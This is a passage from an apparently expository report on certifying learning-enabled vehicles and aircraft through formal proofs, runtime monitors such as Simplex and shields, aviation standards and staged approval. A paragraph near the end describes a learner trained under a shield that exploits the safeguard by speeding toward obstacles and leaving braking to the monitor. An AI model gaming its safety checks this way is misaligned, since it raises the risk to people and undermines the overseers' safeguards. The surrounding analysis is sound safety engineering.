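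M allows the example car a reaction delay of up to 0.5 seconds. If the delay on the test track ranges from 0.32 to 0.46 seconds, M is pessimistic and so far acceptable. A model with a fixed delay of 0.39 seconds might describe the typical stop better, but the car would often react more slowly, and the proof would not cover those stops. The assessor should therefore ask how the manufacturer looked for the worst case, and whether it measured the delay on the processor that goes into the car. The file must also concern the software that customers will receive. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the program changes, can tie the proof to one version.

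Every assumption in E needs its own evidence, such as brake tests for the deceleration and street observations for how people step out. Assumptions can also contradict each other. For example, one engineer might write that every road lets the car brake at 5 m/s² or more, and a colleague working on snowy conditions might add that no road allows more than 4 m/s². No road satisfies both, so a tool can prove anything about the car, including that it never hits anyone. The assessor can guard against this by asking for one ordinary drive that satisfies all the assumptions.

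For the third statement, the assessor needs a list that matches each part of the rule to a formula, a test or a term left open for human judgement. Without it, the assessor can easily overlook a missing duty, because a tool reports a proof of half a rule in the same way as a proof of the whole rule.

The assessor should also be able to reproduce the result. To do this, the assessor needs the model, the formulas, the exact version and settings of the tool, and a description of the computer, since a slower machine may hit a time limit before it finishes. A second run exposes a doctored log or a file from the wrong version, but a bug in the tool will probably produce the same wrong answer both times.

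### Qualifying a tool or checking its output

Tool qualification means showing that a tool is reliable enough for the job a company gives it. In aviation the main guidance is DO-330, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. It has five levels of rigour, and level 1 is the strictest. A code generator can put an error into an aircraft's software, so it needs level 1 for the most critical software. A verifier can only miss an existing error, so it usually needs level 5, or level 4 if the company also uses its results to justify skipping other checks on the more critical software.

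Qualification applies to a specific version and use of a tool. This makes modern verifiers awkward to qualify, because their developers change them often and build them on large solvers that others wrote. A manufacturer that qualifies one release may soon want the next one because it is faster.

The alternative is to have the verifier produce a proof certificate, a record of its argument that a much simpler program can check. When the example car begins to brake, it is 5.5 metres from the crossing, because it has covered 2.5 of the 8 metres during its reaction delay. Let g be the remaining distance and v the speed. A verifier might try thousands of formulas before it finds one that works, such as

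g ≥ v²/10

The certificate can consist of that one line. The checker then confirms three facts:

- the formula is true when braking starts, because 5.5 ≥ 2.5;
- it stays true, because g shrinks at a rate of v, and v²/10 shrinks at least as fast as long as the car brakes at 5 m/s² or more;
- it keeps the car off the crossing, because v²/10 is never negative, so g can't be negative either.

How the verifier found the formula makes no difference.

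In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues (2017) tried both approaches on Kind 2, an open-source model checker. They prepared a qualification package for Kind 2 itself. Separately, they had Kind 2 generate certificates for a small checker to verify, so that a company would need to qualify only the checker. They found the second approach feasible.

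In September 2026, EASA endorsed the underlying principle in a paper for Asia-Pacific authorities. EASA said that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but that a company relying on an output without such a check should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA was discussing AI-based tools used by aviation organisations, but the reasoning applies equally to a verifier that produces a certificate.

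Certificates have practical limits. A 2016 computer proof of a problem about Pythagorean triples was about 200 terabytes. The checker can also have bugs, as a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed.

### From DO-178B to DO-178C

Civil aviation has already adjusted its rules once to accommodate formal methods, for conventional software. DO-178B, which RTCA published in 1992, set out how manufacturers show that airborne software is fit for certification. It assigned software to levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Regulators accepted it as a means of compliance, which is a way of showing that a requirement is met.

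DO-178B relied mainly on reviews and tests. It listed formal methods among the alternatives, but a manufacturer who wanted to use them had to persuade the authority, project by project, that a proof met an objective written with tests in mind. Airbus did so. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) reports that the company began introducing formal techniques into its development process in 2001. On software for the A380, its engineers used a tool called Caveat to prove that individual functions met their detailed requirements, and dropped the corresponding unit tests. In 2003, another tool, Astrée, took 80 minutes to prove that the A340's main flight-control program, which had 132,000 lines, contained no run-time errors such as division by zero.

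A joint committee of RTCA and EUROCAE began revising DO-178B in 2005 and finished DO-178C in December 2011. Its formal methods supplement, DO-333, describes when a proof can replace a review or test. The FAA recognised the new documents in 2013, about twelve years after Airbus started using formal methods in production.

| What the manufacturer has to show | Usual evidence | What DO-333 allows |
|---|---|---|
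| Requirements and design are accurate and consistent | Reviews | Proof, where engineers have written them formally |
| Each function meets its detailed requirements | Unit tests | Proof |
| The verification was thorough | Measurement of how much code the tests exercised | Other checks on completeness |
| The program works on the aircraft's own computer | Tests on that computer | Tests are still necessary |

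The third row had to be rethought for proofs. For level A software, testers have to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If the brakes come on when "a person is ahead and the car is moving", one test must show that the first condition matters and another that the second does. Measuring test coverage this way also reveals code that no test has reached, which may be code nobody asked for. A proof has no test cases, so its coverage can't be measured this way. It can also establish every stated requirement even if the code contains a forgotten test mode that releases the brakes. To meet DO-333, the manufacturer therefore has to show that it has covered each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows and no dead code.

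Regulators conceded that a program can be thoroughly verified without a test for every branch, and users of formal methods agreed to carry out analyses that a mathematician would not normally consider part of a proof. DO-333 also requires evidence that the method is sound (it never reports a property as true when it may be false) and that the engineers have formalised the requirements correctly and justified their assumptions.

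A proof about source code doesn't automatically apply to the program that runs on the aircraft, because the compiler that translates the code may introduce errors. The manufacturer has to show that the properties it proved still hold after compilation, or verify the compiled program separately.

DO-178C also starts from the system's requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control function MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty data from a single sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, so a proof that it met them would not have prevented the accidents.

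In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer call DO-178C the "classic example" of a jointly written standard that the FAA and EASA each accept through their own guidance. A manufacturer can therefore prepare one set of evidence for both regulators.

### The analysis of ACAS X

ACAS X is the FAA's successor to the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its developers had a computer work out the best advice for an enormous number of combinations of position and speed and store it in tables, rather than writing the decision rules by hand. Reviewers can't easily trace these tables to requirements, because no single entry corresponds to a requirement.

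In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues modelled two aircraft. The intruder flies straight at a steady speed. The pilot of the other aircraft reacts to advice from ACAS X after a delay, then accelerates upward or downward until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. The advice is safe if the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The researchers used a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions to prove for which positions and speeds each piece of advice is safe.

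A simple case shows what such a result looks like. Both aircraft are level at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second, and the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Assume that the pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then accelerates upward at 8 ft/s², about a quarter of gravity. The aircraft needs 3.1 seconds to reach the advised climb rate and gains 39 feet in that time. It gains the other 61 feet in 2.4 seconds. In total,

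5 + 3.1 + 2.4 ≈ 10.6 s

pass before it is 100 feet higher. The intruder covers about 8,450 feet in that time, so the advice is safe if the aircraft are at least 8,950 feet apart when the pilot receives it. The real theorem covers all the starting heights, speeds and delays that the model permits.

The researchers then compared the tables with the theorem and found cases in which the advice conflicted with it. These conflicts aren't necessarily defects, because ACAS X reconsiders its advice every second and weak advice can be harmless if stronger advice follows in time. In the example, "Do not descend" lets the pilot stay level and meet the intruder, but it is harmless if enough time remains to climb. In related work, the researchers therefore defined a weaker property, "safeable", which advice satisfies if later advice can still keep the aircraft apart.

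The analysis was part of the development of ACAS X, so the developers learned of the conflicts while they could still change the tables. The researchers also extended their comparison to a later version of the system. The developers had other aims to balance, because pilots may ignore a system that interrupts them too often. The developers might reasonably keep some advice that conflicts with the theorem, but they would then have to explain that choice to an assessor.

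The theorem doesn't depend on how the computer produced the tables, which is its main attraction for a system that changes. If the developers recompute the tables, they only need to repeat the comparison. But the proof assumes that the intruder doesn't turn or change its climb rate, and a comparison at selected points doesn't cover the values between them without further proof.

### Evidence for machine learning in aircraft

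Neural networks undermine some of the evidence that DO-178C normally requires. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

EASA's answer is "learning assurance", a set of planned activities to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new data. Its guidance asks for a measurable bound on how well the model generalises. If a network gives the wrong answer on a share e of n randomly chosen test cases that engineers did not use in training, then with 95 per cent confidence its true error rate is at most

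e + √(3.0/2n)

With 10,000 cases, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. This bound applies to average performance, which can hide failures on a small group, so an assessor may also want a proof for a stated region of inputs.

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07. They set general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA accepted comments until 10 March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September the agency still had to respond to the comments and publish a second proposal, which will adapt the framework to individual parts of aviation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on the 2024 concept paper, whose guidance covers only frozen models.

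Formal methods look promising under that guidance, but their status is unsettled. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis of neural networks among the techniques that EASA is exploring as acceptable means of compliance. In the joint ForMuLA project, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates a mechanical bearing's remaining life. They concluded that such methods can help meet some key objectives of the 2024 paper, including robustness and intended behaviour. For instance, an engineer could try to prove that the estimate never rises when vibration gets worse. Maintenance staff use the network's output on the ground, so the project is a limited precedent for a network that steers an aircraft.

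The industry standard meant to fill the gap is also unfinished. A joint committee created in 2019 is writing ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and supporting documents due in June 2027. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee hasn't agreed on initial guidance for A or B. At the highest level, a manufacturer can use DO-333 for conventional software but has no comparable standard for neural networks.

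EASA's main concern about ED-324 is whether the standard will arrive in time for its rules. The FAA objects that the standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the model that flies. It wants manufacturers to set requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. This suits formal verification quite well, because a verifier can sometimes bound a network's sensitivity for every permitted input, while tests can only sample it.

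The FAA decides case by case, through issue papers that record how a novel design can comply. Collins obtained one for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA classed the function as level D because the pilot always makes the decision. Although the network was only one part of a larger program, the FAA did not relax its demands. Cofer, who reports the case with Bezzecchi and Fabre, works for Collins. The approval shows that a network can pass the existing process with good data and analysis, but it is weak support for using one in a critical function.

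Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that the FAA and EASA both endorse the finished standard, run joint pilot projects and recognise each other's findings. Otherwise, manufacturers may have to prepare separate evidence for each regulator. All three authors work for aerospace companies that would save money under a common process, but assessors would also benefit from evidence that their counterparts abroad had examined using the same criteria.

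### Safety cases for driverless vehicles

In June 2026, one United Nations committee adopted a UN Regulation on automated driving systems for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and another established a companion Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The UN Regulation, which will be Regulation 185, isn't yet in force. Under a notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the parties have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

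Both texts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The management system is the manufacturer's own set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards. Under the Global Technical Regulation, manufacturers must also validate the vehicle in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The safety case must then show that the system can safely perform the whole driving task.

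Regulation 157 contains an exact formula for cut-ins, which an engineer can use almost directly as part of S. A general duty not to pose an unreasonable risk supplies no such formula, so the manufacturer has to choose S and argue that it captures part of the duty. Choosing S gives manufacturers more opportunities to use proofs, but each proof establishes less about compliance with the law.

In a safety case for the example car, the braking proof would support one branch of the argument. If the top claim is that the car rarely hits anyone on a crossing, the manufacturer could break the risk down as

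P(collision) ≤ P(missed detection) + P(poor grip) + P(late step) + P(proof does not apply)

The third term is the chance that somebody steps onto the crossing too late for the car to stop. The last term is the chance of a wrong model, a bug in the tool or a mistake in the formalisation. Suppose the first three terms are 20, 1 and 100 per million crossings. Even if the proof were perfect and the last term were zero, the bound would be 121 per million. Most of that comes from people who step out late, so the manufacturer would do better to slow the car near busy pavements than to check the proof again.

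Assessors have good statistics for some of these terms and almost none for the last. One assessor might treat a published theorem as certain and set the last term to zero. Another might give no credit to a proof without a qualified tool, and a third might accept the manufacturer's explanation because none of its staff can read the formulas. The same car could then pass in one country and fail in another.

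The UN system makes such differences more serious because countries that apply a regulation recognise one another's approvals. A manufacturer could take a weak proof to the least demanding authority and use the approval to sell the car in other countries. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to those that receive an approval from abroad, and the United Kingdom replied that it applied only to the authority that grants one. The country where the car drives may therefore depend heavily on a foreign authority's judgement.

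A draft guidance document is meant to help authorities interpret the requirements. For proofs, a useful minimum would be the three statements about model, environment and rule, plus a certificate or a second tool. A safety case can include more kinds of evidence than a fixed test and can address hazards that no test designer foresaw, but the result depends more on who reads it.

### Harmonised standards

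For many products, including medical devices and industrial robots, the EU has another route that leaves less to the individual assessor. The European Commission asks European standards bodies to write a standard in support of a law. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the standard becomes a harmonised standard. A product that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

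Article 40 of the AI Act applies this system to high-risk AI. Manufacturers don't have to use the standards, but those that don't must show compliance another way. EASA is writing its own specifications for aircraft in response to the Act.

A harmonised standard could specify a formal property, the range of inputs for which it must hold, and the kind of certificate a manufacturer must supply. Assessors across the EU would then apply the same criteria to a proof. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 24029-2, which covers formal methods for neural-network robustness, creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it, or a European version of it, in the Official Journal.

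The presumption covers only what the standard covers. If a standard for delivery robots specified how to prove that a robot stops in time but did not cover detection, a manufacturer that followed it would still need separate evidence that the robot can detect people. If the standard only required a documented development process, a manufacturer could gain the presumption without proving anything about the robot. The FAA's complaint about ED-324 is similar.

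In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and that the Commission had been wrong to withhold four of them, mostly on toy safety, from two organisations that had asked for copies. A formal specification in such a standard would probably have to be public too, so outside mathematicians and road-safety groups could check it for mistakes before a manufacturer relied on it.

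## Checking a changing system during operation

A proof that an assessor accepted for one version of a controller may not hold after the manufacturer retrains it. The manufacturer can avoid repeating much of the work by proving properties of the parts around the controller. If a small program that never changes can always stop the car, and always takes over early enough, the proof needs almost no assumptions about the controller.

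### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that has not been shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The inventors of Simplex wanted to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while a system was running. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to 1998. They credit Sha, who used the design in an aerospace context in 2001, with the idea of using "simplicity to control complexity".

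The backup can be far less capable than the learner. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. A car's backup may only brake, so engineers can verify it without working out how the car should overtake or find an address.

Suppose a learning controller drives the car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes take effect 0.2 seconds after the monitor decides to intervene, and the backup then brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs

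20 × 0.2 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 4 + 40 = 44 m

so the monitor must act at least 44 metres before the obstacle. For any speed v and gap g, the car can still stop if

g ≥ 0.2v + v²/10

The manufacturer has to prove two things:

- whenever this inequality holds, the backup can stop the car before the obstacle;
- the monitor always hands control to the backup while the inequality still holds.

The proof's only assumption about the learner is a limit on how far and how fast it could drive the car before the monitor's next check, and the car's engine sets that limit. For this proof, the set C of permitted versions can contain every possible learner, provided the monitor, the switch and the backup stay the same. The manufacturer can therefore retrain the learner every month or let it learn on the road. But the proof covers only collisions with obstacles the monitor can detect. It doesn't show that the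 learner obeys speed limits or gives way to pedestrians.

On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the car needs

4 + 20²/(2 × 3) ≈ 71 m

and the old threshold is unsafe. If the monitor still waits until the gap is 44 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 46 km/h.

### Shields and monitors derived from proofs

A Simplex monitor takes control from the learner for a while, whereas a shield intervenes on single actions. The shield blocks any action that could make a violation unavoidable and lets the learner choose among the rest. Some shields choose the replacement action themselves. Shields are common in reinforcement learning because engineers can keep them on during training to prevent the most dangerous trials.

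For example, a delivery robot moves along a row of paving slabs towards a kerb. At each step it moves 0, 1 or 2 slabs, and this number can change by at most 1 from one step to the next. The robot has just moved 2 slabs and has two free slabs ahead. If it moved 2 again, it would reach the last slab, but it could then slow only to 1, so the next step would take it over the kerb. The shield therefore blocks the move of 2. The robot can still move 1 slab and then stop.

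A tool can compute such a shield by working backwards. It marks every state beyond the kerb as forbidden, then marks every state from which all actions lead to a forbidden state, and repeats this second step until it finds no more. The shield blocks every action that leads to a marked state. The calculation grows quickly. A model with ten variables that can each take 100 values has 10²⁰ states, so engineers usually have to simplify the model first.

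Simplex and shields both depend on a model of how the machine moves. A monitor derived from a proof can check whether the real machine still moves that way. An engineer or a tool takes the conditions that the proof relies on and turns each into a test on sensor readings. The braking proof relies on the car losing at least 5 m/s of speed per second, so the test, for readings Δt seconds apart, is

new speed ≤ old speed − 5Δt

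With readings every 0.1 seconds, a car braking from 20 m/s should have slowed to 19.5 m/s or less by the next reading. On the wet road it is still travelling at 19.7 m/s, and the monitor reports that the proof no longer applies. By then the car has less than 40 metres left and needs more than 60 to stop. Deriving the monitor's tests from the proof makes it less likely that an engineer will forget a condition, but it doesn't guarantee that a warning will come in time.

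| Design | What it checks | What happens if the check fails | What the proof must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Whether the backup can still keep the machine safe | The backup takes over | The monitor, the switch and the backup |
| Shield | Whether a proposed action leaves a safe way to continue | The shield blocks or replaces the action | The safe actions in a model of the machine |
| Proof-derived monitor | Whether sensor readings fit the proof's assumptions | It gives a warning or triggers a backup | That passing the tests makes the original proof apply |

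Engineers can combine these designs and can also use a neural certificate, a network whose output is meant to show that a system's behaviour is safe. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes verifying these certificates while the system operates. It points out that some systems override unsafe commands using certificates that nobody has formally verified, so those systems have no guarantee of correctness.

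### Tests in aircraft

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a runtime safeguard called Guardrails on a modified F-16 fighter jet in September 2024 (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). A human pilot took the place of the untrusted controller and tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position.

Guardrails continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, at that moment. Let h be the smallest safety margin along the predicted path. Instead of switching abruptly, Guardrails blends the two commands:

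command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the backup starts to have an effect. If β were 0.01 per foot, the backup would have a weight of 0.7 per cent at a margin of 500 feet, 37 per cent at 100 feet and 100 per cent at zero. The pilot therefore flies almost normally until the aircraft gets close to a limit, so the backup reduces performance only slightly.

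The aircraft completed all 14 test points over five flights. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then to descend below 18,700 feet, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between those altitudes. In another, the load limits were 0.2 and 4 g, and the pilot demanded far more than 4 g. The measured load went past the limits by fractions of a g.

Singletary and colleagues count that test as a success, and the pilot was certainly safer than without the system. But the flight would have violated a strict specification of "never more than 4 g". In their model, the load approaches the commanded value without overshooting it, so limiting the command was enough, but the real aircraft did overshoot. A designer who needed a hard limit of 4 g would have to command somewhat less.

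Even if the test points had been a random sample, fourteen successes would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent. A learning controller might also try combinations of commands that no pilot would think of.

Collins Aerospace has tested the approach with neural networks. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer) describes a demonstration in which a network taxied an aircraft while several different monitors kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) presents a later demonstration with Boeing, in which a neural planner and a conventional backup planner each proposed a path around another aircraft. A selector predicted the outcome of both and chose one. The scenarios included a moving storm and a deliberately defective network.

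Researchers also examined Boeing's network with the verifier Marabou and found that the network didn't turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which is the sort of error the selector has to catch. The demonstration shows that the design can work, but Cofer's presentation has no figures for how often the selector intervened or how much longer the flights became.

Ancel (2024) reports NASA flight tests in which onboard software detected hazards and commanded manoeuvres to avoid them. An earlier hazard analysis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), sets out requirements for a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft back into formation. One requirement is to test the safeguards with a scripted controller as well as with the network, which is sensible because a well-trained network might seldom trigger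 them.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

ASTM International, a standards body, turned the Simplex idea into a drone standard, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) applies to any "complex function", meaning a function, such as a learned autopilot, that has not gone through an accepted assurance process. The designer must surround this function with an input manager that checks sensor data, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function.

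The designer also has to calculate the system's coverage:

coverage = situations a monitor can judge ∩ situations a recovery function can handle

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must hold. Suppose the car's monitor can detect obstacles up to 60 metres away. At 20 m/s, the backup needs 44 metres on a dry road and 71 metres on a wet one, so only the dry road is covered. The designer must ensure that the system operates only within its coverage, so the car would have to slow to about 18 m/s on a wet road.

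ASTM also requires the designer to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, to prevent harmful jolts during a transfer of control, and to detect failures in the safeguards. The recovery function may use only checked data. The output must always come from exactly one source, and it is unclear whether a blended design like Guardrails meets this requirement. ASTM recommends, but does not require, setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing rapid switching back and forth.

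Nagarajan and colleagues say the safeguards need the same level of assurance as the function they protect. If an autopilot failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and backup must all meet the most rigorous level. The approach therefore saves work only if those parts are much simpler than the autopilot. ASTM also expects the approach to let companies upgrade the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

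Regulators have been involved with F3269 but have made little visible use of it. One of Nagarajan's co-authors on the paper, who helped draft the standard, works for the FAA. The 2017 edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, was meant to help companies give aviation authorities evidence. Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have published a general acceptance of the standard as a means of compliance, so a company would probably have to negotiate its use for each project. One of EASA's own means of compliance for drone equipment excludes AI technologies, which EASA warns may need a separate demonstration.

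British rules require a similar result without prescribing the design. Under *COR*, the Civil Aviation Authority's containment requirements for drones, no single failure may take a drone beyond the buffer around its permitted area. Software whose errors could directly cause this must meet a standard that the authority accepts. A manufacturer could propose F3269 as that standard.

### How the safeguards fail

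A monitor can't respond to a hazard it can't observe, such as a person hidden behind a van or a road with too little grip. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² shows only that the road allows at least 2 m/s². Whether it allows 5 m/s² becomes clear only when the car needs to brake that hard. In the vehicle's records, this failure appears as a collision or near miss in which the monitor raised no alarm, or raised one only after the backup had started to brake.

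The monitor may also miss a hazard because it shares a detector with the learner. If the retrained detector misses a pedestrian, the learner drives on and the monitor does not intervene. The proof then no longer covers every possible learner, because retraining has changed the monitor's input as well. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear power, where the main worry about common failures in digital control systems is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence there is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception and uses different algorithms or sensors to reduce shared faults.

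Switching even a fraction of a second late can cause a collision. Suppose the monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, and just after a check at slightly more than 44 metres the learner accelerates at 2 m/s². At the next check the gap is 42 metres and the speed is 20.2 m/s. The car now needs 44.8 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 19 km/h. The threshold has to be 46.9 metres to allow for this delay. Often the first sign of late switching is that the car stops closer to the obstacle than calculated.

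The backup may itself be dangerous. A lorry following 25 metres behind at 20 m/s needs 70 metres to stop if its driver takes a second to react and it brakes at 4 m/s². The car stops within 40 metres of starting to brake, which leaves the lorry at most 65 metres, so the lorry hits it. Similarly, an aircraft system that pulls up to avoid the ground could fly into another aircraft. Singletary and colleagues describe integrated systems that guard against both kinds of collision. Accidents that begin shortly after the backup takes over suggest this kind of fault.

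A vehicle can get stuck even if each of its stops is safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most driving safeguards focus on local dangers such as collisions, and proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its journey.

Setting the threshold to 71 metres everywhere to allow for wet roads could cause unnecessary takeovers. If the learner normally starts to brake 60 metres before a queue and stops smoothly 5 metres short of it, the backup never intervenes with a 44-metre threshold but takes over at every queue with a 71-metre one, even on dry roads. Passengers would find this unpleasant, and the operator would be tempted to switch the monitor off. Control can also switch back and forth between the learner and the backup if the monitor returns it as soon as the gap is barely sufficient. The usual remedy is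 to wait for a larger margin before returning control. *Synergistic Simplex* describes another approach, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary takeovers.

The hardest failure to notice may be a learner that comes to depend on the monitor. If engineers train it with a shield on and reward it for short journeys, it may learn to drive at full speed towards every obstacle and leave the braking to the shield. The proof still holds, but the risk changes:

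collision rate = rate of dangerous situations × P(safeguard fails in one)

Suppose the safeguard fails in one out of every 1,000 dangerous situations, because of a wet road or a faulty sensor. A learner that needs the safeguard once every 10,000 km crashes about once every 10 million km. If a retrained version needs it once every 100 km, it crashes about once every 100,000 km, even though the monitor and the backup are unchanged.

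Engineers can discourage this by penalising each intervention during training and testing every new version in simulation with the shield off. ASTM advises against using runtime safeguards to make up for a poorly designed function. A regulator could also add a maximum intervention rate to the definition of C and use data from the whole fleet to check compliance. The manufacturer could still retrain the learner, as long as it didn't rely on the backup more often than the limit allowed.

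### Self-certification during operation

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose a broader check than Simplex, which addresses the next few seconds. Their self-certifying machine keeps assessing whether it remains within the bounds under which a regulator certified it. In regulation, self-certification usually means a manufacturer's declaration that its product complies. Here the machine makes a related assessment on the manufacturer's behalf, but it can't give itself a new certificate.

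The machine needs a safety model, which records the limits and assumptions from the original certification, and a self model, which describes the current condition of its parts. Suppose wear has reduced the car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, a fixed Simplex monitor would still wait until 44 metres to intervene. A self-certifying car that measured the wear would calculate that it now needs 54 metres and detect that it was outside the assumptions of its proof. It could then slow down or request a repair.

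Fisher and colleagues give the example of a drone that must send its flight status to its operator at least once a second. In temporal logic the requirement is

G F[0, 1 s] send_status

where F[0, 1 s] means "at some point within the next second". When the drone's health checks detect a damaged antenna, the self model changes and a monitor reports that the drone can no longer meet the requirement. The decision-making software then looks for another way to send the status. If there is none, the drone may have to make an emergency landing.

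The example also contains a small logical error. The self model defines the antenna as working if and only if the drone can both send and receive. If the antenna is broken, the drone has lost at least one of these abilities, but the monitor infers that it can't send. As Fisher and colleagues go on to suggest, the drone may have lost only the ability to receive. It would then still meet the requirement. An unnecessary emergency landing could be more dangerous than the fault.

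Errors like this are easy to make because engineers would at first write the monitors by hand. Certification documents are long and informal, and Fisher and colleagues expect that extracting monitors from them automatically would be extremely complex. They suggest formally verifying the monitors, which are simpler than the whole machine. Verification can show that a monitor matches its formula, but somebody still has to compare the formula with the certificate, and do so again when an update changes the safety case.

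The machine's model of itself can also be wrong. The machine can easily detect a sensor that reports 10 times a second instead of 20. A sensor that has lost its calibration is harder to detect, because it may keep reporting 20 times a second with false values. The machine would need a second source of information, or a precise description of plausible readings, to tell that it had left its certified bounds.

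## Approving in stages and monitoring in service

An onboard monitor can detect that a car has left its certified bounds, but it can't show whether the regulator drew those bounds in the right place or whether the car is ready for roads outside them. To judge that, the regulator needs evidence from many machines over a long time. It also needs an approval it can widen or narrow as the evidence comes in.

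### Permission for a use in a context

Dynamic certification, which Bakirtzis and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces a single yes-or-no decision with a list of permitted uses and the contexts in which each is allowed. The regulator might let the example car carry passengers on dry city streets but only parcels on wet ones, and ban it from driving on snow.

The context determines E in the notation M, E ⊨ S, and the use can change S, because a car carrying passengers may have to brake more gently than one carrying parcels. To extend approval to a new context, engineers usually keep M, replace E and check whether the claim still holds. On packed snow the claim fails, because the example car can't stop within 8 metres. If the manufacturer lowers the approach speed there from 5 to 4.5 m/s, the car stops within 7.3 metres and the regulator can consider approving that pair of use and context.

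Bakirtzis and colleagues start from a base model with four parts:

- the modules, meaning the system's components and what each one does, such as a detector and a braking controller;
- the contexts in which the system should be able to work;
- the mappings from each context to the behaviour that counts as success, such as stopping when somebody is on the crossing;
- the variations it should tolerate, such as glare or a pedestrian in dark clothes.

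Engineers may have to guess parts of this model at first, but they can revise any part later. Conventional certification mostly treats the design as fixed and determines where the machine may operate. Under dynamic certification, a failure in heavy rain could lead the regulator to prohibit operation in rain or the manufacturer to add a sensor.

### Three stages, in both directions

Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or simulator. Engineers check that the modules together produce the intended behaviour, and build the base model that they will correct using later tests.

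In transitional testing, the machine works in real surroundings under close control, for instance in an industrial park with little public traffic. Testers deliberately put it in difficult situations to find out where it fails. Engineers learn more about a car's limits when it fails 5 of 20 hard tests than when it passes 200 easy ones, and they can add what they learn from the failures to the model.

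In confirmatory testing, the system serves ordinary users under supervision, within the permitted pairs. The regulator requires heavy monitoring at first and gradually relaxes it. This stage measures reliability, and it can also reveal that a machine works as designed but its specification defines success wrongly. For example, a delivery robot may meet its specification while waiting for its customer in the middle of a narrow pavement, where it blocks a wheelchair user.

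A machine can move back a stage as well as forward. In their 2024 follow-up, Bakirtzis and colleagues describe a drone that starts in rural areas by day and later gets permission to fly at night or over denser neighbourhoods. If its performance worsens or a new risk appears, the overseers restrict or revoke the permission.

The model for this approach is the FDA's approval of medicines, first for narrow uses and then for broader ones. Bakirtzis and colleagues treat it as proof that staged approval can work, not as a procedure to copy. An important difference is that a drug's molecule stays the same between trials, while a car may get new software every month.

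### The delivery drone

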